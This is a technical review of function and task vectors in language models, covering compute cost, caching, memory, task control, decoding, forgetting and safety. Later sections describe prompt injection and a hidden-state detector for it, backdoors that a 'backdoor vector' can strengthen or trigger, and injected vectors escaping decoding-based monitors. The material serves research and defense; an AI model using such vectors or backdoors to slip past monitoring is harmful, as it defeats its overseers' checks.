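Park and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on AG News, a dataset for sorting news stories by topic, using one NVIDIA A6000 graphics card. With a function vector, the total was 269.8 minutes for 1,000 prompts and 411.2 minutes for 10,000. The additional 9,000 prompts took 141.4 minutes, or 15.7 per 1,000, which leaves about 254 minutes of one-time work, mostly the search for attention heads. Ten-shot prompts took 24.8 minutes per 1,000, about nine more than with the vector, so the vector saves time overall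 only after nearly 28,000 prompts.

By the same calculation, SITE, which learns which attention heads' outputs to replace, breaks even much earlier, and so do most of the methods that Kwon and colleagues timed. Their tests also used Llama-3.1-8B, but with about 30 demonstrations and eight classification datasets.

| Test | Method | One-time work | Per 1,000 queries, vector | Per 1,000 queries, few-shot | Break-even |
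|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Function vector | 254 min | 15.7 min | 24.8 min | 27,800 queries |
| Park and colleagues | I2CL | 13 min | 16.5 min | 24.8 min | 1,600 queries |
| Park and colleagues | SITE | 5 min | 16.7 min | 24.8 min | 650 queries |
| Kwon and colleagues | Function vector | 199 s | 61 s | 224 s | 1,200 queries |
| Kwon and colleagues | Linear task vector | 43 s | 23 s | 224 s | 210 queries |
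| Kwon and colleagues | Task vector | 28 s | 24 s | 224 s | 140 queries |
| Kwon and colleagues | I2CL, default strengths | 1.3 s | 25 s | 224 s | 7 queries |

Multimodal task vectors were slower than the ten-shot prompts in the A6000 test, so they never reached a break-even point. They took about 32 minutes per 1,000 prompts because of an inefficient loop in the original code. After Park and colleagues improved the code, the method was still slightly slower than SITE.

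A break-even point based on time doesn't account for lost accuracy. In the tests by Kwon and colleagues, the function vector was 16 percentage points less accurate than demonstrations. By the time it had saved as much time as its extraction took, it would have given about 195 more wrong answers. SITE avoids this problem because it is usually more accurate than ten-shot prompts. A short written instruction needs no extraction.

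Few-shot prompts took 1.6 times as long as zero-shot prompts in the SITE experiments and ten times as long in Kwon and colleagues' test. The number of demonstrations explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Kwon and colleagues only compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, which takes one pass through the model. In the SITE experiments, the model wrote out its answers, which takes time with or without demonstrations. A vector therefore saves a smaller share of the total time when answers are long.

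### Two very different extraction times

Building a function vector for Llama-3.1-8B took 254 minutes in one test and 199 seconds in the other, so the first took about 77 times as long. Patching heads one at a time can explain the longer time. The model has 1,024 heads, and Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled prompts per task, so a full search on one task takes 25,600 patched runs. Completing them in 254 minutes means 0.6 seconds per run, which is plausible for ten-shot prompts on an A6000.

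The shorter figure, 199 seconds, is harder to reconcile with a full search. Kwon and colleagues used newer graphics cards, an RTX 6000 Ada or an RTX 4090, but one of their few-shot queries took 0.224 seconds, so 199 seconds is only enough for about 890 such runs, fewer than one per head. They kept only ten heads, averaging their outputs over 20 trials, but keeping fewer heads doesn't shorten the search, because finding the best ten requires scoring every head. They probably either left the search out of their timing or processed many patched runs at once.

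One search can serve every task, so the search time per task falls as more tasks share it. If ten tasks shared the 254-minute search, each would start saving time after about 2,800 prompts, plus a few more to make up for the averaging. Attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut, would shorten the search much further, because 25 shuffled prompts would need about 25 forward and backward passes instead of 25,600 runs. Since the long search can be avoided, low accuracy is the more serious obstacle to using function vectors.

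Software may also explain why the function vector made queries slower in one test. Kwon and colleagues measured 0.061 seconds per query with the vector and 0.022 without it. Adding 4,096 numbers to a hidden state takes very little computation compared with the billions of operations needed to process a token, and in the A6000 test the function vector ran at almost exactly zero-shot speed.

*CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that accept images, gives a rough idea of how much delay hooks can cause. Hooks are small functions that interrupt a model to change its activations. Using them to disable selected heads added 3.9 milliseconds (1.9%) in one model with 4 billion weights and 6.2 milliseconds (14%) in another, although the number of matrix operations stayed the same. The study timed only one example per model, so these figures are weak evidence.

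### Demonstrations with images

The savings are largest for models that accept images, because each demonstration includes its own image. Ding and colleagues timed Idefics2-8B answering questions from the VQAv2 dataset on one NVIDIA H200. STAVE, their method of adding two trained vectors at the model's input, took as long as a zero-shot prompt.

| Prompt | Tokens | Time to first token | Time for 20 tokens | Peak memory |
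|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 128 | 98 ms | 560 ms | 16.5 GiB |
| STAVE | 128 | 98 ms | 560 ms | 16.5 GiB |
| 8 demonstrations | 1,026 | 1,430 ms | 2,021 ms | 29.8 GiB |
| 16 demonstrations | 1,922 | 2,854 ms | 3,605 ms | 43.0 GiB |
| 32 demonstrations | 3,717 | 5,877 ms | 6,933 ms | 68.7 GiB |

With STAVE, Idefics2 produced its first token 15 times as fast as with an eight-demonstration prompt, and a 20-token answer 3.6 times as fast. It was also more accurate, scoring 73.4% compared with 67.4%. The first token took 60 times as long with 32 demonstrations as with STAVE, but few people would choose that prompt because the model scored only 53.8% with it.

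On a smaller A100 card with 40 GB of memory, Ding and colleagues tested two models and two other settings for visual questions. With 16 demonstrations, the first token took 8 to 13 times as long as with STAVE. Qwen-VL ran out of memory with 32 demonstrations, so some users can run a task only with the vectors.

These measurements leave out STAVE's training, which takes much more memory than answering a query. A break-even point can't be calculated without a training time.

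In the same test, LoRA took 33.6 milliseconds per generated token, compared with 23.9 for STAVE. The difference is partly due to the test keeping LoRA's added matrices separate from the model's weights. Merging them removes the extra computation, but a server then needs a separate copy of the merged weights for each task.

### Prefix caching

Attention heads compute a key and a value for every token. A token's key helps determine how much attention later tokens pay to it, and its value is the information they copy. Prefix caching stores these keys and values so that the model doesn't have to compute them again:

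1. Put the demonstrations at the start of the prompt, before anything that changes between queries.
2. Run the model on them once and store the keys and values from every layer.
3. For a new query, such as "Kenya →", load the stored keys and values and run the model only on the query's tokens.
4. Discard the query's own keys and values, and reuse the stored ones for the next query.

This works because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the demonstrations for France, Japan and Peru have the same keys and values whichever country comes next. Apart from small rounding differences, the model gives the same answer as it would after processing the full prompt.

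Prefix caching works only if the new prompt begins with the same tokens as the stored one, so it doesn't help when each query gets different demonstrations. A single fixed vector can't replace those demonstrations either, because it stays the same for every query.

The query's tokens still have to attend to the stored demonstrations. In a model with 8 billion weights, processing one token takes about 16 billion operations. For Llama-3.1-8B, attending to 300 stored tokens adds roughly

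$$4 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 \times 300 \approx 157 \text{ million}$$

operations, or 1%. Here 4,096 is the combined length of a layer's head outputs, 32 is the number of layers, and the factor of 4 covers comparing keys and adding up values. The extra work would match the model's other computation at about 30,000 stored tokens. Caching thus removes nearly all the computation for a short set of demonstrations, but much less for a set that fills a long context window.

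The image test gives some direct evidence of how much cached demonstrations slow generation. Once the model starts writing an answer, it has already stored the demonstrations' keys and values, so the extra time per token reflects the work of attending to them. Each token took 23.9 milliseconds without demonstrations, 24.0 with eight and 26.1 with 32. The 32-demonstration prompt, at 3,717 tokens, slowed writing by only 9%.

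Ding and colleagues did not use prefix caching, so the model processed their few-shot prompts again for every query. The other researchers' timings suggest that they didn't use it either. In Kwon and colleagues' measurements, few-shot queries took ten times as long as zero-shot ones, which would be surprising if the model had reused its work on the demonstrations. Park and colleagues assume that the model stores keys and values while it writes an answer, but this ordinary caching applies only within a single query.

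Prefix caching would make the break-even points much later. This assumes that caching removes 90% of the extra time that demonstrations add to a query, but the true figure depends on the software and the length of the prompt.

| Method and test | Break-even without caching | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, Park and colleagues | 27,800 queries | about 290,000 queries |
| SITE, Park and colleagues | 650 queries | never |
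| Function vector, Kwon and colleagues | 1,200 queries | never |
| Linear task vector, Kwon and colleagues | 210 queries | 2,200 queries |
| Task vector, Kwon and colleagues | 140 queries | 1,500 queries |

SITE would be slightly slower than the cached prompt, but its higher accuracy could still justify using it. The untrained vectors would start to save time only after thousands of queries, by a few hundredths of a second per query, and they would still make more mistakes than the prompt they replaced.

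### Memory

Vectors take up far less memory than cached demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and the heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values with 128 entries per token. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, one token needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

where the first 2 counts keys and values separately. The table compares what each method has to store for one task in this model, with every number at 16 bits.

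| Stored for one task | Size |
|---|---|
| One function vector or task vector | 8 KiB |
| STAVE's two vectors | 16 KiB |
| SITE's averages and mixing weights | 258 KiB |
| LoRA, with 3.4 million added weights | 6.5 MiB |
| Linear task vector | 32 MiB |
| Keys and values for 300 tokens of demonstrations | 37.5 MiB |

A single vector is 4,800 times smaller than the cached demonstrations, but the linear task vector, which is a matrix, needs almost as much memory as the cache.

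For one task, the difference in memory hardly matters. The model's weights occupy about 15 GiB, so a 37.5 MiB cache adds about 0.25%. A service with 1,000 tasks would need about 37 GiB to cache all their demonstrations, but only 8 MiB to store 1,000 vectors. The service could keep rarely used caches in slower memory or recompute them when needed, but either would add a delay.

Serving many queries at once also increases the memory reads needed for the cache. To generate each token, the hardware reads the model's weights once for the whole batch, but it may have to read the stored demonstrations separately for each query. With 100 queries in a batch, that would add 3.7 GiB of reads to the 15 GiB for the weights, unless the software can share the stored copy between queries. Vectors avoid these extra reads, which could be a significant benefit for a busy server, but the published timings don't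 measure it.

The case for replacing a cache with a vector is strongest when the set of demonstrations is very long. At 128 KiB per token, a cache of 100,000 tokens takes up 12 GiB, while a vector stays the same size however many demonstrations go into it. But the untrained vectors improve little with extra demonstrations, so a user with that many examples would probably need a trained vector or LoRA.

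### Access, software and use in practice

Customers of commercial AI services generally can't inject vectors. Park and colleagues note that SITE can't run on proprietary models, and even STAVE, which changes only the input embeddings, requires the model's weights for training.

These customers can often use prefix caching instead, so their realistic choice is between cached demonstrations and a better instruction. Providers that offer caching usually charge less for cached tokens than for new ones, though the discount, minimum prompt length and storage time vary. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, for example, 300 tokens of demonstrations would cost as much as 30 ordinary tokens, which is still more than a 16-token instruction would cost.

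People who run open models themselves can use any of these methods, but some take more engineering than others. vLLM, a widely used server for such models, supports prefix caching and LoRA. The program llama.cpp can add vectors to the hidden states at chosen layers, but it adds them at every token, whereas the original function vectors and task vectors act only at the last token of a bare query. Methods that replace the outputs of individual heads, such as SITE, generally need custom code.

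STAVE should be easier to install because it makes all its changes to the embeddings before the first layer runs. However, it scales those changes by prompt length, so when a prompt begins with a long fixed instruction, the instruction's embeddings vary slightly with the length of the question. A server therefore can't reuse the instruction's exact keys and values for questions of different lengths. Function vectors and SITE don't have this problem, since they leave everything before the last token unchanged.

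Running times don't include the time spent labelling data. If labelling took a minute per example, the 40 or so examples that SITE needs would take about 40 minutes to label, roughly eight times as long as its computation. A ten-shot prompt needs only ten examples, and the same text can be reused in a new model, while a user generally has to rebuild and retest a vector.

Park and colleagues suggest that vectors could also let an organization share a task without sharing the private examples behind it. They warn, however, that someone could use a vector to hide harmful content from the people who run it. They recommend screening vectors before release and filtering the model's outputs, because a vector, unlike a prompt, can't be checked by reading it.

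The evidence for savings comes from benchmarks on single graphics cards, and Ding and colleagues processed one query at a time. Production servers handle many users at once, which changes the computing resources that both caching and injection require. A convincing test would compare a trained vector with a cached prompt, a written instruction and merged LoRA weights on the same server, under the same traffic.

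## Using the vectors to control a model's behavior

A vector might offer better control than a cached prompt, even where the prompt takes less compute or is more accurate. A user might use one to switch a task on in the middle of a sentence, override the examples in a prompt, or combine two tasks without examples of the combination. Researchers have tried all of these, but they rarely compared the vector with a prompt written for the same purpose.

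### Triggering a task in ordinary text

Todd and colleagues put words into five sentence templates and let GPT-J continue each one, with and without the antonym vector. They counted an answer as correct if the right antonym appeared within five new tokens.

| Template, with x standing for the word | GPT-J alone | With the antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3% | 67.7% |
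| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| Two sentences about finding x in a book and checking a dictionary, ending in "it means" | 2.7% | 46.0% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The vector worked about as well in these sentences as on bare queries, where it reached 48%, although none of them looks like the word lists the vector came from. The last template calls for a synonym, but the model still produced the antonym about half the time.

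The English-French vector can make GPT-J keep writing in French after it translates a word. It worked as intended after 'The word "daily" means', where GPT-J wrote "tous les jours" instead of "every day". But when the sentence was about a synonym for "link", the model gave "lien" and then continued in French. The vector came from pairs of single words, so it seems to include a general tendency to write French. Adding it at every new token probably made the problem worse, and stopping after the first word might prevent it. The capitals vector caused less trouble in the published example, where GPT-J named Amsterdam for the Netherlands and continued in ordinary English.

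With a model that follows instructions well, a user could get an antonym or a translation by putting a request before the sentence. The vector's advantage is that the user can start or stop applying it at any token, without adding text or recomputing anything before that token. Few users are likely to need this, and the experiments didn't test whether an instruction would have worked as well.

### Overriding demonstrations

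Hendel and colleagues tested what happens when a task vector conflicts with the prompt. They gave the model demonstrations of one task and replaced the last token's hidden state with the vector for a different task. For example, after demonstrations of "next letter", the query "c" should give "d", but inserting the uppercase vector should change the answer to "C".

| Demonstrated task | Injected task | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task, with injection |
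|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model usually performed the injected task rather than the demonstrated one. Although the later layers could still attend to the demonstrations, they evidently didn't often recover the original task from them. However, replacing the hidden state also erased everything the last token had gathered from the demonstrations up to that layer, which strongly favored the injected task. The test covered only three pairs of tasks.

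Anyone who controls the prompt can delete unwanted demonstrations. Overriding them with a vector is more useful when someone else wrote part of the prompt, but that person might have written it to resist being overridden, and these demonstrations were not adversarial.

### Combining tasks by addition

Suppose we want GPT-J to read a list of countries and name the capital of the last one. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", it should answer "Paris". Todd and colleagues built a vector for this task from the vectors for three simpler ones:

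$$v_{\text{last-capital}} = v_{\text{last-copy}} + v_{\text{first-capital}} - v_{\text{first-copy}}$$

The three tasks are to repeat the last item (France), name the capital of the first (Rome) and repeat the first (Italy). To see why this might work, suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $p$ that selects an item and a part $t$ that says what to do with it. Then

$$(p_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{copy}}) + (p_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{capital}}) - (p_{\text{first}} + t_{\text{copy}}) = p_{\text{last}} + t_{\text{capital}}$$

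The unwanted parts cancel. If the two parts interact, so that the model selects the last item differently when it has to name a capital, the sum will be inaccurate.

The table compares the composed vector with ten demonstrations of the combined task and with an ordinary function vector extracted from such demonstrations. Unlike most of the paper's results, the results in this table cover all the test questions, including those the model got wrong when given demonstrations.

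| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Ordinary function vector | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalize the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the company that makes it | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalize | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

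The composed vector scored higher than the demonstrations on three of the eight tasks and lower on the other five. Its average score was 43%, compared with 60% for the demonstrations and 31% for the ordinary vector.

Todd and colleagues suggest that composition may work because selecting a word and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms. But all eight tasks have this structure, so it can't explain why the method succeeds with capitals and fails with past tenses. How well the individual vectors work seems to matter more. On single words, GPT-J's vectors for capitals and capitalizing reached 83% and 71%, and the compositions based on these two operations reached 60% and 76%. The vectors for antonyms, plurals, French and past tenses reached only 20 to 48%, and their compositions reached 6 to 29%. Whether composition beats demonstrations also depends on how well the demonstrations work.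 Given ten examples, GPT-J was rather poor at naming the last country's capital, which left plenty of room for improvement, but it already reached 90% on plurals.

Trained vectors can also be added together. In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per task on ten labelled pairs, at layer 4 of Llama-3-8B. They then added the vectors for two tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating into French, to produce the French word for a term's opposite. For comparison, they trained a new vector on ten examples of the combined task. The table shows how often the answer exactly matched the expected one, with scores from GPT-4's more lenient grading in brackets.

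| Combined task | Sum of two vectors | New vector for the combination |
|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 32% (73%) | 55% (90%) |
| German antonym | 24% (31%) | 55% (72%) |
| French synonym | 64% (85%) | 77% (94%) |
| German synonym | 60% (90%) | 78% (98%) |

The single vectors scored 51% on antonyms and 80% on French. A model that did the two steps in sequence with independent errors would be right about 41% of the time, so the sum's 32% is a modest loss. The synonym results are less convincing because the sum did much better on French synonyms than the synonym vector did on English ones (35%), which suggests that translation alone often gave an accepted answer.

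Adding vectors requires no examples of the combined task, which could help someone with many possible combinations. But here it saved only ten labelled pairs and lowered exact-match accuracy by 13 to 31 points. A short written request such as "Give the French word for the opposite" also requires no examples, but neither paper tested this kind of prompt. Nguyen and colleagues did test ten-shot prompts on the single tasks, but these had 0% exact-match accuracy on antonyms and French. Llama-3-8B scores much higher in other studies, so their setup probably put ordinary prompts at a disadvantage.

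They also trained vectors to make the model's answers to survey questions resemble those of a particular group, such as people with incomes below $30,000. This is hard with demonstrations because the target is a spread of opinions rather than one right answer. Averaged over four groups, the mismatch (Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the model's answers and the group's was 0.27 with the vector and 2.07 with a ten-shot prompt. They trained the vectors directly on the survey distributions, which gave the vectors a large advantage. Some of the gain may also come from making the model less certain in general. Testing each group's vector on the other groups would show how much of the gain is specific to the group.

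### Reading the task from the vector

Someone who wants to use another person's vector can first try to find out what it does by decoding it into words with the logit lens. This works well for GPT-J's capitals vector, which decodes into the names of capitals, but other tasks are harder to recognize, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the accuracy of substitute vectors that Todd and colleagues built to decode into the same words as the original.

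| Task | Top decoded words | Original vector | Substitute, top 100 words | Substitute, whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47% | 23% | 27% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Capitalize | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 71% | 6% | 52% |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" | 45% | 5% | 42% |

A reader could guess the first two tasks and might guess the third, but could not guess the fourth. For the French vector, a substitute that matches its whole decoded vocabulary works almost as well as the original. The decoded probabilities evidently contain information about the task, but not in the top words a person would look at.

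Whole hidden states can be somewhat easier to read. When Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors from LLaMA 13B, the top ten words for the "previous letter" task included "alphabet" and "preceding", and those for French-to-English translation included "English" and "equivalent". None of these words had appeared in the prompts. But most of the other words in the translation list were irrelevant, and the list for turning verbs into their "-ing" form was mainly names and fragments. The relevant words are also much easier to spot when you already know the task.

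*Steerable but Not Decodable* ran a larger study with its 12 tasks and six models. Each vector is the average hidden state with demonstrations minus the average without them. The test prompts all named the task, as in "The capital of Kenya is", but the vectors still raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 points, depending on the model, at the best layer and strength.

Decoding the vectors revealed very little. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 words were correct answers for the task, depending on the model. Vectors for plurals and past tenses decoded into junk even when they worked more than 90% of the time. Todd and colleagues got better results for the same two tasks, perhaps because a sum of selected heads' outputs contains less unrelated information than a difference between hidden states.

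The paper's main analysis used the logit lens to look for the answer rather than the task. For each model and task, it checked whether the vector gave more than 10% accuracy and whether, without the vector, the logit lens ranked the right answer among its top ten words more than 10% of the time in at least one layer.

| | Vector works | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

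The paper emphasizes the ten cases in which the vector works but the answer can't be read with the lens. In the base Llama model, for instance, the vector reached 88% on capitals, while the lens found the right capital at most 5.6% of the time. Fitting a simple correction to each layer before decoding closed only one of 14 such gaps (the table lists fewer).

A small neural network trained to find the answer did better, succeeding in five of the ten cases. To test whether it was exploiting a shortcut, it was compared with a control, the same network trained on randomly reassigned answers. For object colors, the network had the right answer in its top ten 82 to 88% of the time, but the control did at least as well, because there are so few common colors that listing them is usually enough.

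Whether the answer becomes readable after injection matters more for monitoring. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, injection raised readability on object colors from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama model, the right capital was readable at most 7.8% of the time at any layer, even after injection. The paper concludes that monitoring tools based on decoding could miss an injected vector entirely.

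That conclusion may be right, but the gaps are probably exaggerated. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token. So if the steered Llama model names the right capital 88% of the time, the capital should usually be readable there, unless it comes a few tokens later or the two tests are scored differently. A steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five new tokens, but the lens was scored only on the very next one. The widest gap, 96% against 5%, was for naming a word's first letter, where any short output that happened to contain the letter may have counted as correct in the steering test.

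The paper's practical advice is to test a vector by what it makes the model do, and this advice doesn't depend on these details. But testing can only reveal behavior that someone thinks to look for. Comparing an unknown vector with known ones might help, since vectors for the same task tend to cluster. However, vectors for one task can point in nearly unrelated directions when they come from different prompt formats.

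### Detecting hijacked tasks

Reading the task from a model's hidden states works much better with a trained classifier. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used one to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email given to the model. The method has three steps.

1. Run the model on the user's request alone and record the last token's hidden states.
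2. Run it again with the outside text included and record them again.
3. Give the difference to a linear classifier trained to tell clean texts from ones with hidden instructions.

The classifier's ROC AUC was above 0.99 in all six models, where 1 would mean it scored every poisoned text higher than every clean one. The test set included malicious instructions and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), neither of which was in the training data. The classifier also beat two existing detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Shields, so the hidden states gave an advantage here. When the prompt firmly stated that the text contained instructions the model should ignore, the signal was much weaker. This suggests that the classifier responds to what the model treats as an instruction, not only to the wording.

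Like task vectors, the method relies on the idea that the last token's hidden state represents the current task, but it never injects anything and doesn't identify the new task. Even a very accurate detector can be a nuisance when attacks are rare. If one document in 10,000 contained an attack and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack.

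### Steering a model away from recognizing faces

The best example of a vector succeeding where prompts failed comes from age estimation, which some countries want platforms to use to keep minors away from certain content. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* that models that accept images often try to recognize the person and recall their age instead of judging it from the photo. Gemma 3 estimated the actor Will Smith's age as 50 in a picture taken when he was 32.

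The researchers recorded the last token's hidden states in the first half of the layers. They averaged these separately for people the model could name ($t_{\text{known}}$) and people it could not ($t_{\text{unknown}}$). For each new photo, they changed the hidden states $t$ to

$$t + 3\,(t_{\text{unknown}} - t_{\text{known}})$$

The strength of 3 was chosen by hand on separate photos. The table shows the average error in years on AgeDB, which contains celebrities, and FG-Net, which does not.

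| Model | AgeDB, normal | AgeDB, steered | FG-Net, normal | FG-Net, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.21 | 8.93 | 7.06 | 7.13 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 8.94 | 7.78 | 9.03 | 7.02 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.48 | 8.01 | 8.36 | 6.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 13.52 | 10.72 | 8.80 | 7.17 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 5.23 | 5.08 |

The error fell by 10.8% on average and by up to 25%. Gemma 4, the most accurate model, got slightly worse on AgeDB and barely improved on FG-Net. Imgrund and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore what they knew about the person or to focus on appearance, but these prompts made no difference. They describe these attempts only briefly, so a better prompt might still exist.

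It's also not clear that the vector works by suppressing recognition. The largest improvement was for Gemma 3 on FG-Net, yet the researchers' measure detected no recognition attempts there. Celebrities' photos differ from other people's in many ways, including lighting and makeup, so the vector may partly correct some other bias. A random vector of the same length, or one based on photo quality, would have been a useful control.

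The researchers call these task vectors, but compute them from differences between two kinds of input rather than from demonstrations. This makes the vectors more like the steering vectors used for traits such as honesty. The researchers couldn't steer Gemini 3 Flash, which had the largest estimated recognition effect of the six models, because they had no access to its hidden states.

### Explaining and limiting forgetting

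Fine-tuning a model on new tasks often damages its older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, used function vectors to investigate why. They divide a model's prediction into two parts:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta$$

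Here $\theta$ is the task, represented by a function vector. $P(\theta \mid x)$ describes which task the prompt $x$ triggers, and $P(y \mid x, \theta)$ describes how the model performs that task. Fine-tuning could damage either part, but the researchers argue that it mostly damages $P(\theta \mid x)$, so that the model keeps the old skill but the prompt no longer triggers it.

Researchers fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of tasks and tracked the function vectors for tests of general ability. When performance on a test fell, its vector usually moved away from the original, and when performance recovered, it tended to move back. Adding the original model's vector to a fine-tuned model raised its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by an average of 7.3 points. In another case, subtracting the vector for the newly learned task raised the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1.

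These repairs are good evidence that some of the old skill survives, though fine-tuning may have damaged it. Reporting the best of five layers makes the repairs look somewhat more effective than they would be in practice.

Jiang and colleagues also used the idea to prevent forgetting, by adding two penalties to the usual training loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{LM}} + \alpha_1 \ell_{\text{FV}} + \alpha_2 \ell_{\text{KL}}$$

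The first penalty, $\ell_{\text{FV}}$, keeps the outputs of the function-vector heads close to what they were before training on the new task. The second, $\ell_{\text{KL}}$, keeps the new model's predictions close to those of the previous model with the task's function vector added. The table shows average scores for Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned with LoRA on three sequences of tasks. Before fine-tuning, its general ability score was 49.9 without demonstrations and 54.4 with five.

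| Fine-tuning tasks | Method | General ability, zero-shot | General ability, five-shot | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | LoRA | 45.8 | 27.7 | 83.8 |
| Classification | LoRA with penalties | 49.8 | 53.2 | 85.5 |
| Mixed | LoRA | 47.6 | 37.2 | 54.3 |
| Mixed | LoRA with penalties | 50.2 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| TRACE (questions, code, mathematics, summaries) | LoRA | 46.2 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
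| TRACE | LoRA with penalties | 53.1 | 54.3 | 53.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning harmed learning from demonstrations far more than zero-shot performance, and the penalties prevented nearly all of this harm. They also generally helped when combined with three other methods for reducing forgetting, but with one of these, the score on TRACE's new tasks fell by 8.8 points. The main comparison doesn't include the same penalty on randomly chosen heads, so it's unclear how much the choice of heads matters. This is one of the most useful applications of function vectors so far, and it uses them only during training, so users of the finished model don't have to inject anything.

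*Grow, Don't Overwrite* (Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues, 2026) uses function vectors only to measure forgetting. Its method duplicates part of each feed-forward block, rescales it so that the model's output stays the same, and trains only the new copy. After Gemma3-1B was trained this way to judge whether one statement follows from another, the function vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original, compared with 0.28 after ordinary fine-tuning. On translation, the figures were 0.76 and 0.58. Even with a similarity of 0.95, only five of the ten most influential heads were the same as before, so this overlap is probably a noisy measure. Testing the old skills directly is simpler, but the vectors can give a clue about why a skill has declined.

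### Safety uses

Most safety research on injected vectors concerns traits, such as honesty or a tendency to refuse requests, and uses steering vectors. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to build one. The researcher takes multiple-choice questions about a trait, runs the model on each question once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the answer that doesn't, and averages the difference between the hidden states. This method uses no demonstrations and no mapping from inputs to outputs, so results with these vectors are little evidence about function vectors. In the paper's tests on 40 datasets, the effect of steering vectors varied widely between questions, and for several datasets the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions.

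Function vectors proper have few safety uses. The closest work is on backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants during fine-tuning and that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) look for the attention heads responsible. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), their method disables each head in turn, measures the average effect on the backdoor's output, and builds a "backdoor vector" from the most important heads. Adding this vector while the model runs strengthens the backdoor, and subtracting it suppresses the backdoor.

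A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduced the results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat but disputes what they mean. The usual measure, attack success rate, checks only whether the model still produces one exact sentence. If a backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests, and it still refuses them but in slightly different words, the backdoor counts as removed. The measure also doesn't test whether the model still gives useful answers to normal prompts.

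Even a backdoor vector that passed a stricter test would have limited use as a defense. Scoring the heads requires examples of the triggered backdoor, so the defender must already know the trigger and could block it in the input. The same vector would also let an attacker set off the behavior without the trigger. Todd and colleagues warned in 2023 that people could inject or amplify harmful functions as easily as useful ones.
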